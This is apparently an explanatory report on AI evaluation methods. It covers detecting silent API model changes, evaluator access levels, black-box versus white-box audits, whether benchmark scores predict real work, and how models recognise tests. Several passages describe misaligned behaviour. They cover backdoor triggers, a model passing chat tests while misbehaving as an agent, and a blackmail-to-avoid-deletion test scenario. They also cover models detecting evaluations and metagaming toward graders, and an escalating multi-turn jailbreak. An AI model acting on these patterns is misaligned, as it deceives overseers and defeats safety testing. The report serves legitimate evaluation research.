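Outsiders cannot run the original version of a commercial model whose weights are secret, but they can compare the API's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues did this by sending the letter "x" to an endpoint every hour, asking for a single token in reply and recording the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages. In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further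 training. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

The team tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers in this way for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved models with public weights, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The team had no independent record of when changes happened. It asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two said it makes changes regularly. The results also do not show whether a change came from the model, its settings or the hardware.

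The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes happen at random at that rate, the chance that an endpoint changes during a week-long test is less than 2%, and the chance that it changes at least once between two tests a year apart is about 58%. Undisclosed changes are therefore a bigger problem for comparisons over time than for a single evaluation.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model when its API returns only text. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. At this temperature, a model should always choose the most likely token, but on these prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, so tiny variations in the computation make the output flip between them. Even a small change to the weights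 usually breaks the tie and stops the flipping, so the tester sends the same prompts again later to check whether the model has changed.

The method identified lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. Together AI confirmed one of them in its public change log, which shows that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so these results may not apply to the leading commercial models. Hidden reasoning can also prevent the method from working. In a separate survey, the team could not test two OpenAI models with public weights on Amazon's service because it did not return the start of the models' output.

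#### Partial substitution and unofficial resellers

A dishonest provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model. Suppose the advertised model would score 60% on a test and the substitute 40%. If the substitute handles a fifth of the requests, the expected score is 56%. With 200 tasks, the confidence interval is about ±7 points, so the tester would probably not notice the substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method that looks for individual answers that are very unlikely to have come from the advertised model. Partial substitution produces some of these while leaving most answers as they were, whereas a legitimate difference in settings, such as a new temperature or system prompt, changes all the answers somewhat. TokenRhythm reports that the method works with few queries and a controlled rate of false alarms.

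The largest errors in these studies come from unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of the 17 services they found. They compared the endpoints' answers with "fingerprints" of known models, and 11 of the 24 did not match the advertised model. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. In safety tests, some endpoints gave less harmful answers than the official model, while others had nearly twice its harmfulness score. Zhang and colleagues caution that fingerprints can support a claim that a reseller substituted another model but cannot prove it, and they do not extend their findings to the other 14 services.

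In principle, a provider could prove cryptographically that a particular model produced an answer. This requires the provider's cooperation and is still too slow for ordinary use. In one system, a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes several minutes.

### Remedies that keep the test behavioural

A tester can reduce many of these errors without looking inside the model. The simplest precaution is to request a dated version and record the provider, date and settings. The tester can also send a few tied prompts before, during and after the test, and investigate any change in the answers. Other researchers can repeat the test only if the developer keeps the old version available after releasing a new one.

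Other remedies need more help from the developer. The developer can switch off the filters for the evaluator's account, which separates what the model can do from what the filters allow. Testing both with and without filters is better still, because the unfiltered results indicate what someone who finds a jailbreak could get from the model, and the filtered results indicate what an ordinary customer could get. The developer can also provide the model's full reasoning.

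The developer can also remove refusals by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to decline harmful requests. Testing this version gives a better estimate of what the model knows. However, the public will use a different model, so the helpful-only version's behaviour is poor evidence about the released model's propensities.

Charnock and colleagues count all of these as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs. The term covers both a customer with an ordinary account and an evaluator who has an unfiltered model months before release. Auditors who report only that they had "black-box access" leave out information readers need to interpret the result.

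### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code does not specify exactly what that includes, but says it may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each standard.

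| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard in the code** | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| **Access to the model** | Black-box: queries before release, versions from different stages of training, a helpful-only version, full reasoning, filters on or off | Adds grey-box access: further training on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Adds white-box access: activations, gradients, further training towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
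| **Information** | System prompt, outline of the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Adds tool and sampling settings and detailed methods of internal tests | Adds detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Might suit** | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capabilities | A release decision that depends on the evaluation |

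Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum that the code requires. Some of this comes directly from the text, which says that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Other parts are inferences. For example, the code requires that evaluators who monitor a model after release have access to its reasoning and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should probably get the same access before release because the security risks and costs would be similar. They acknowledge that the code can be interpreted in other ways, and that a company that follows best practice may still fall short of it.

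Charnock and colleagues class further training on an evaluator's data as grey-box access, but others often call it white-box. A list of what the evaluator could do is therefore more informative than a label.

### What outside evaluators receive

When Charnock and colleagues reviewed the public record in January 2026, evaluators often got less access than AL1. The UK's AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With so little time, evaluators can find obvious vulnerabilities but usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

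Some evaluators had received parts of AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how they worked and where they were weak. Developers had also let some outsiders train models on their own data or see token probabilities. OpenAI had assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is useful but hard for an outsider to verify. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, but they note that companies may provide access they do not disclose.

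### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors often need more than a system's inputs and outputs. With only these, auditors cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which to try and are likely to miss rare failures. Their choice of questions can bias the results, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also struggle to explain a system's decisions, or to help the developer correct them, from its outputs alone.

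Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, meaning information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had.

Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, replied to each of these points in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She does not have to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. She thinks an auditor should establish whether the system is harming anyone and leave finding the cause to the engineers who will fix it. An auditor who did both, she argues, would have an incentive to find problems that are easy to fix. She considers explanations of how algorithms think "almost always nonsense", and does not care about flaws in a system's reasoning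 as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

The two sides are largely discussing different kinds of audit. O'Neil's approach suits claims about how a system has treated people, such as the claim that a hiring program rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. An auditor can check this with a large number of past decisions. If the women fared worse, knowing the program's internals would help to fix the problem but would not change the finding.

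O'Neil's method requires records from the company that used the system. Casper and colleagues would call this outside-the-box access. She gets the records from client companies, or through regulators who insist on them. An API does not provide them, and for an unreleased model they do not exist. Her reply therefore supports audits that ignore a system's internals, but it does not show that an API is enough.

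Casper and colleagues' argument is stronger for claims that something will not happen, such as that a model will never help anyone make a weapon. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate in similar conversations is below about 1 in 1,000. But this bound does not cover an attacker's prompts, which are not chosen at random. A model can also contain a hidden trigger, such as the year 2024 in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment. A tester could run any number of prompts that gave the year as 2023 without revealing it.

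White-box access gives auditors more ways to search for such failures. They can use gradients to find harmful prompts efficiently, or train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. These searches can strengthen a claim of safety but cannot prove it, because they can also miss failures. Showing that a model can do something dangerous is easier, because one genuine, repeatable success through an API is enough. Access to the internals would add little.

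Claims about why a system made a decision are harder to settle. Casper and colleagues note that EU law may entitle people to an explanation when an automated decision harms them. Outputs alone are weak evidence for such an explanation, since a system can reach the same decision for different reasons. This favours white-box access, but O'Neil's scepticism is also reasonable, because current methods of interpreting models are so incomplete.

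### The security case against wider access

Every additional form of access gives an evaluator, or someone who steals the evaluator's credentials, more opportunity to do harm. A helpful-only model could assist with a cyberattack. Notes on how an evaluator got past a filter would help criminals. Token probabilities can expose trade secrets. Carlini and colleagues used them to work out part of a commercial model's architecture, including the size of its internal layers. Charnock and colleagues add that activations and gradients could make it easier to reconstruct a model's parameters. Evaluators who work for several developers might also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

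Wider access also takes up a developer's time, because staff have to set it up, supervise it and answer questions. A longer evaluation may delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model during the evaluation, the results may not apply to the released version.

Developers can reduce these risks without refusing access. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analyses they like on the developer's computers but cannot copy the parameters. Developers can also use temporary accounts, activity logs, secure rooms and confidentiality agreements, as companies in other industries do with their auditors. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. The evidence is fairly good where developers have already given evaluators similar access. It is weaker for AL3, where it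 relies on analogies with other industries and on tools that are still immature. Secure enclaves, for example, would let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but they require all parties to be online at once, and such privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for very large computations.

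## Whether scores on realistic tasks predict real work

A tester with good access to a model can measure its test performance accurately, but the score may still be a poor guide to how the model would perform in an office or a laboratory. Testers try to make scores more predictive by designing tasks that resemble real work, and researchers have begun to check whether scores on these tasks predict performance outside the test. Most of the evidence comes from software and biology.

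### The parts of realism

A test can be realistic in some ways and artificial in others. The table breaks realism into seven parts, with the login repair as the example.

| Part | Artificial version | Realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the task** | The tester invents a fault | A customer reports one |
| **Instructions** | They state the fault and the condition for success | "Some people can get in without a password" |
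| **Tools** | A file editor and a test runner | The company's whole codebase, logs and messages |
| **Length** | One small repair | A week of connected changes |
| **Consequences of error** | The tester deletes the container | Customers lose access to their accounts |
| **Other people** | None | A customer to question and a colleague who reviews the code |
| **Standard of acceptance** | Two unit tests | The reviewer agrees to use the repair |

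SWE-bench Verified resembles real work in some ways but not others. Its tasks are real, and Epoch AI notes that the model receives what a maintainer (a developer who looks after a project and decides which changes to accept) would see: the code before the repair and the description of the fault. However, most of the repairs are small. In one sample of the tasks, the human repairs changed about 17 lines of code on average. The agent cannot ask anyone questions, a bad repair harms no one, and unit tests determine whether a repair passes.

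Making a task more realistic can create new problems. Real faults and their repairs are often public, so a model may have seen the answer in training, which is less likely with a fault the tester has just invented. Long tasks also use many more tokens. Testers cannot let an agent lock real customers out of their accounts, so they have to simulate the consequences.

Including other people is particularly expensive, and most tests leave them out. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, 2026) argue that this omission matters because most systems will work alongside people. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that maximising a model's accuracy on its own could make the team of person and model less effective, because people struggled to judge when to rely on a complex model. How people use a model also matters. Chen and Chan found that non-experts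 produced better creative work when a model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when the model wrote the draft, because they stuck too closely to it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting the cost by testing models alone for quick screening, with simulated human partners during development, and with real participants when a system is close to release. They accept that simulated partners probably show less tiredness, bias and variety than real users.

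### Asking a model what it would do

Safety tests that only ask a model how it would act remove nearly all of this realism. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that anyone who uses the answers to judge an agent's safety assumes that a model's answers about described situations generalise to what it does in real situations when it runs inside a harness, also called a scaffold. They call this assumption "scaffold-generalization". The tester also has to assume that behaviour in some real situations generalises to others, but most tests rely on this assumption too.

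Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between answering a question and acting as an agent:

- **Inputs.** An agent may have to infer important facts that a questionnaire states outright.
- **Outputs.** A model that answers a questionnaire usually chooses from options the tester wrote. An agent builds its actions from small steps, such as copying a file or opening a network connection, which may each look harmless.
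- **Interaction.** A questionnaire usually ends after one answer. An agent sees the result of each step and adjusts, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.
- **Internal processing.** The planning prompts and memory that a harness supplies can change an agent's decisions.

There is some evidence that each difference matters. Models often change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model says under one wording that it would report a fraud, and under another that it would keep quiet, at least one answer is wrong about what it would do. Testers measuring ability can average the scores from several wordings, but averaging is less useful for answers like these because there is no behaviour halfway between reporting a fraud and keeping quiet.

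The evidence on outputs and processing mostly concerns ability. In one experiment, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions about time, while a similar model without tools answered 3.9% correctly. In another, 13.6% of o1-preview's solutions to machine-learning competitions beat the median human, and a better harness raised that share to 59.1%. For interaction, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a jailbreak that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. It succeeded against GPT-4 in 56% of attempts, so a model's reply to a single harmful request is weak evidence of what it will do by the end of a long conversation.

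The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who applied a standard form of training with human feedback to a misaligned model. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. A tester who used only the chat tests would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

These results are good reason to doubt that a model that gives safe answers will act safely as an agent. They are weaker evidence against using questionnaires to rank models. If the models with the safest answers also tended to be the safest agents, a questionnaire could help a company choose between them even if it understated how dangerous each one was. To test whether they do, researchers would need to compare many models' answers with their actions in matching situations.

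Letting the agent act in a simulated office is better, but it still tests only one harness. Once a model is available through an API, customers can put it in harnesses the developer has never seen. The agent may also recognise the simulation as a test and behave differently.

### How researchers check predictions

One way to test predictive validity is to collect test scores and real outcomes for several systems and calculate the correlation between them. There are usually too few systems for a precise estimate. With five models and a correlation of 0.8, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99, so the true correlation could plausibly be weakly negative or nearly perfect. The correlation can also be misleading if the models were released at different times. Newer models are better at most things, so across several years of models, scores on a spelling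 test might correlate well with success at programming. That correlation would not help a company choose between two models released in the same month.

Researchers can also ask practitioners to judge work that has already passed the automated scorer. This shows whether the test's standard matches the practitioners' own, but not how much the work would help them in practice.

A randomised trial can directly measure how AI assistance affects real work. Researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get AI assistance, then compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so a large enough difference is good evidence that the AI caused it. But trials are slow, so newer models may have replaced the ones tested by the time the results come out. Trials also measure a person working with a model, whereas most benchmarks measure the model alone.

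Many practitioners treat benchmark scores with caution. For *More than Marketing* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, policy and product development about how they used benchmarks. A low score could stop them from deploying a model, but a high score was not enough to make them deploy it. Those in product and policy roles often ran their own tests as well, because the public benchmarks were too far from their intended use. The paper also cites a study of five AI tools in a US hospital. The tools had been accurate when compared with experts' labels, but none met the expectations this accuracy had created.

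### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified to judge code that had passed the benchmark's unit tests. Five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, had attempted the same 95 tasks from these projects. The maintainers reviewed every repair that passed and decided whether to merge it (add it to the project) or request changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

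Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose a model passes the unit tests on 60% of tasks, and maintainers would merge its repairs on 34%. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%, which is 10 points below its test score.

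The adjustment reduced the average gap in the study from 35 points to 24 (standard error 2.7). Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The adjustment is uncertain, partly because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 human repairs. Its confidence interval is about ±13 points, which METR did not include in its error bars. In the worked example, a baseline of 55% would raise the adjusted rate to 62%, and a baseline of 81% would lower it to 42%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human repairs, which would make the baseline too high and the models look worse than they are.

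The maintainers rejected some repairs for failing to fix the fault or for breaking other code, and others for poor quality, such as long-winded code that ignored the project's conventions. Unit tests cannot detect most quality problems, so models with similar scores can differ in important ways. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality.

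A higher score can also overstate how much a model has improved at real work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 51 tasks and Opus 4 passed 60, but the share of repairs that maintainers would merge hardly rose between the two models. Much of the improvement in the score came from repairs that passed the tests but were too badly written to merge.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a repair after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet than it would be in practice.

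It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. METR suspects that other benchmarks treated as measures of usefulness at work have similar problems, such as GDPval-AA, which is built on professional tasks from many occupations, but it did not study that benchmark.

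#### Tests that reject good work

Valid repairs can also fail unit tests. METR's main calculation assumes that maintainers would have rejected every repair that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed repairs from 27 tasks, and found one task (3.7%) where a valid repair had failed the tests. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI found more in an audit released in February 2026. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed and reported that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the full benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated the benchmark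 "Flawed".

The results of METR's check and OpenAI's audit are compatible. OpenAI concentrated on tasks that models often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. It also checked whether the tests would reject any correct solution, while METR checked whether the particular repairs the tests rejected were correct. A faulty test can still reject a bad repair, so the two checks can give different results for the same test.

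Faulty tests lower a model's score, while lenient tests and memorised answers raise it. These errors are unlikely to cancel out, and their balance changes as models improve. If 16% of the tasks have faulty tests, a model that scores above 84% must have passed some of those tasks with a solution that the faulty tests happen to accept. This is easier for a model that remembers the original repair, so a higher score near the top of the scale may partly reflect better memory.

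### Trials with software developers

Code that needs more work can still save a developer time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this at METR with 16 developers. On average, the developers had worked for five years on the projects in the study, which were large and had high standards. They listed real tasks that they wanted to complete, and the researchers decided by the equivalent of a coin toss whether AI was allowed for each one. When it was, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI was

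S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time.

The developers completed 246 tasks, and those with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The simple ratio of average times gave a slowdown of 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted for the tasks with AI allowed being slightly harder, judging by the developers' advance estimates. The developers had predicted before starting that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had reduced it by 20%.

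Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before deciding which ones would allow AI. This avoided a problem in earlier studies that counted lines of code or changes, because AI can increase both without helping developers get more done. In this trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour of work they had forecast, so a study that counted lines might have reported a large gain in productivity.

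At the time, the best models could complete about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Several differences between the benchmark and the trial help explain why AI did not make the developers faster. They already knew their projects well, and much of what they knew was not written down where a model could use it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Developers accepted less than 44% of AI-generated code and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. In preliminary tests on some of these projects, fully autonomous agents often got the core of a repair right but left out documentation or tests, or broke style rules.

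The result applies to experienced developers on mature projects they know well. Becker and colleagues say it is compatible with large gains on small new projects, or for developers working on unfamiliar code.

#### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

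METR considers these figures an unreliable measure of the effect of AI, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. For example, if a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest, the true average saving is 25%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of only 17%.

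Other problems made the estimate less certain. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR believes AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much more.

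#### Surveys and records of finished work

Surveys produce much larger figures. In METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. Median estimates of how much the tools had increased the value of respondents' work ranged from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, during the period when Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown.

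The survey covered different people from the trial and measured reported value rather than speed. But developers in the trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by almost 40 percentage points, so self-reports are weak evidence. METR's own staff, who probably had that result in mind, gave the lowest estimates of the change in value of any group in the survey.

Epoch AI has tried to measure output from records of finished work. It took 7,524 changes that developers had merged into OpenAI's Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026, and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. The measure counts only work that a real project accepted, but the times are models' estimates, and without a comparison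 group, Epoch AI can't determine how much of the increase AI caused. The contributors may also be unusually good at using AI coding tools, since they work on one.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Experts scored only 21.1% on the text-only questions, but random guessing would score at most about 6%, because each question presents 4 to 10 statements and a test taker has to identify all the true ones. In the test's original study, by Götting and colleagues, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

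Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models with such high scores help beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their VCT scores, and the models ran without safety classifiers, so filters are unlikely to explain the result. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals without instructions and had to work out which materials to use.

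Hong and colleagues' main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed three tasks that together represent the central part of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that falls between the benchmark and the laboratory trial. Novices worked on eight sets of written and computing tasks, including the VCT, either with models or with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

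| Study | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Götting and colleagues | Model alone and experts | Written virology questions | The best model did better than 94% of experts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices with and without models | Written and computing tasks | Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices with and without models | Physical laboratory work | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without completed the main tasks |

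#### Why the results are compatible

The VCT compares a model's written answers with an expert's, while the laboratory trial compares what two groups of beginners achieved in hands-on work. A model could give better answers than an expert and still make little difference to the beginners if something other than a lack of knowledge was holding them back.

Suppose a beginner must choose the right procedure and then carry it out correctly to finish a workflow. Without a model, the chance of choosing correctly is 50% and the chance of carrying the procedure out is 10%, so 5% of beginners finish. If a model raises the first chance to 90% and leaves the second unchanged, 9% finish. The beginners' knowledge has improved greatly, but in a group of 77 this adds only about three successes, too few for a trial of this size to distinguish from luck.

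The trial was too small to detect moderate effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the work proved much harder than they expected. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The confidence interval for the main result runs from a reduction of about three-quarters in the success rate to an increase of more than two and a half times. The trial therefore does not rule out that the models helped.

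There are signs that the models gave some help. Participants with models had a higher completion rate than those without at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that models would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the range includes 1, which would mean no effect. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold increase in accuracy on written tasks, but the range makes a fourfold increase in success look unlikely for laboratory work with these models.

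Novices also failed to use some of the models' ability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used models to answer the same questions. The novices either did not get the models' best answers or did not recognise them. In the laboratory, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does.

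The three studies suggest that a model's advantage shrinks when a beginner has to use it, and shrinks again when the work becomes physical. How much it shrinks each time is uncertain because the studies used different people and measured different things. Only ten people took the six written benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' study, and the participants knew whether they had a model.

For someone assessing the risk of misuse, the VCT is evidence about the quality of the advice a model can give. The trial is better evidence about what beginners could do with chat models in mid-2025. It is not a worst-case estimate, because newer models, more skilled users or software built for laboratory work could increase the benefit. However, the trial also made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the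 materials themselves.

### When scores did predict performance

Success on written tests did carry over to parts of the laboratory trial. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner. These results call for some caution because Hong and colleagues compared several tasks, and excluding people who dropped out can make the two groups less alike.

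In molecular cloning, another task in the trial, participants had to choose specific pieces of DNA and chemicals, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. People with models first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. For cell culture, by contrast, the models could supply step-by-step instructions, which is close to what a written test measures. A beginner can also see under a microscope when cells are dying, but probably cannot tell a wrong DNA sequence from a right one.

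There is a similar contrast in software. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, with or without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster. The task needed no knowledge of an existing project, and the programmers could see the automated tests their program had to pass. Becker and colleagues point out that models had probably seen many similar programs in training. The task was therefore much like those in coding benchmarks, and success on them was a good guide to success on it. In the mature projects that Becker and colleagues studied, developers had to meet unwritten requirements and satisfy another person with their work.

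In these cases, scores predicted performance best when the instructions contained everything the model needed, the user could quickly recognise a bad answer, and success at work was judged by a standard close to the test's. Using real tasks was not enough, since SWE-bench Verified scores still overestimated how often maintainers would accept the code.

A failure can be more informative than a pass. In METR's check, the maintainers reviewed code that had failed the unit tests on 27 tasks, and agreed that the repairs were inadequate on 26 of them. Code must work before it can be merged, so a repair that fails a sound test is unlikely to be accepted, whereas one that passes may still fall short in other ways. This also helps explain why the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed used benchmarks to reject models more often than to adopt them. A low score justifies rejection only if the tests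 are sound and the tester has tried hard to get the model's best performance.

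## When a model recognises that it is being tested

A test score doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave in real use if the model behaves differently in tests, which it can do only if it has some cue that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested *evaluation awareness*. The term refers to measurable signs, such as a remark in the model's reasoning or a pattern in its activations, and implies nothing about consciousness.

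Awareness of being tested matters most for tests of propensities. A model usually has no reason to botch a login repair because it suspects a test. But an agent that would otherwise read confidential files might leave them alone if it suspected that somebody was watching.

### How a test gives itself away

A tester might invent a small company for an agent to work in. The login program is in a folder of four tidy files with no record of earlier changes. The customer is named John Smith and the company is named Example Ltd. The agent reads in one email that the company will delete it tonight, and the next email contains information it could use to blackmail the manager responsible. A real company's folder would hold years of changes, abandoned files and routine messages.

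The clues are often cruder. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked a model to distinguish tests from real conversations, then read its reasoning. The model relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

More capable models notice subtler flaws in test environments, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists flaws such as synthetic data, obstacles that look staged and inconsistent answers from tools.

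### Measuring awareness

Whether a model can recognise a test, whether it says so and whether it then behaves differently are separate questions. Researchers study the first two mainly by asking the model, reading its reasoning or examining its activations.

The earliest evidence came from unprompted remarks. In 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus had reasoned about being in a test while it was looking for information in a text. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) credits Needham and colleagues with a systematic 2025 study of how models distinguish tests from real use. It also reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 transcripts of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model could identify the transcripts as tests and often recognised their precise purpose. Constantin (2026) writes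 in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the firm Neo Research reported in 2026 that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being evaluated.

#### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI applied three measures to GPT-5.2. For the first, a separate copy of the model read the full record of a conversation or task and classified it as real use or a test. For the second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. The third was "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) argues that metagaming makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret.

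| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The measures can differ widely, as they did on the reward-hacking tests, which offer the model a shortcut to a high score. GPT-5.2 could identify every one of them as a test when asked, but it mentioned this in its reasoning in only 1.2% of cases. Neither figure establishes how often it noticed unprompted, because it may have noticed without mentioning it, and the question may have prompted the recognition.

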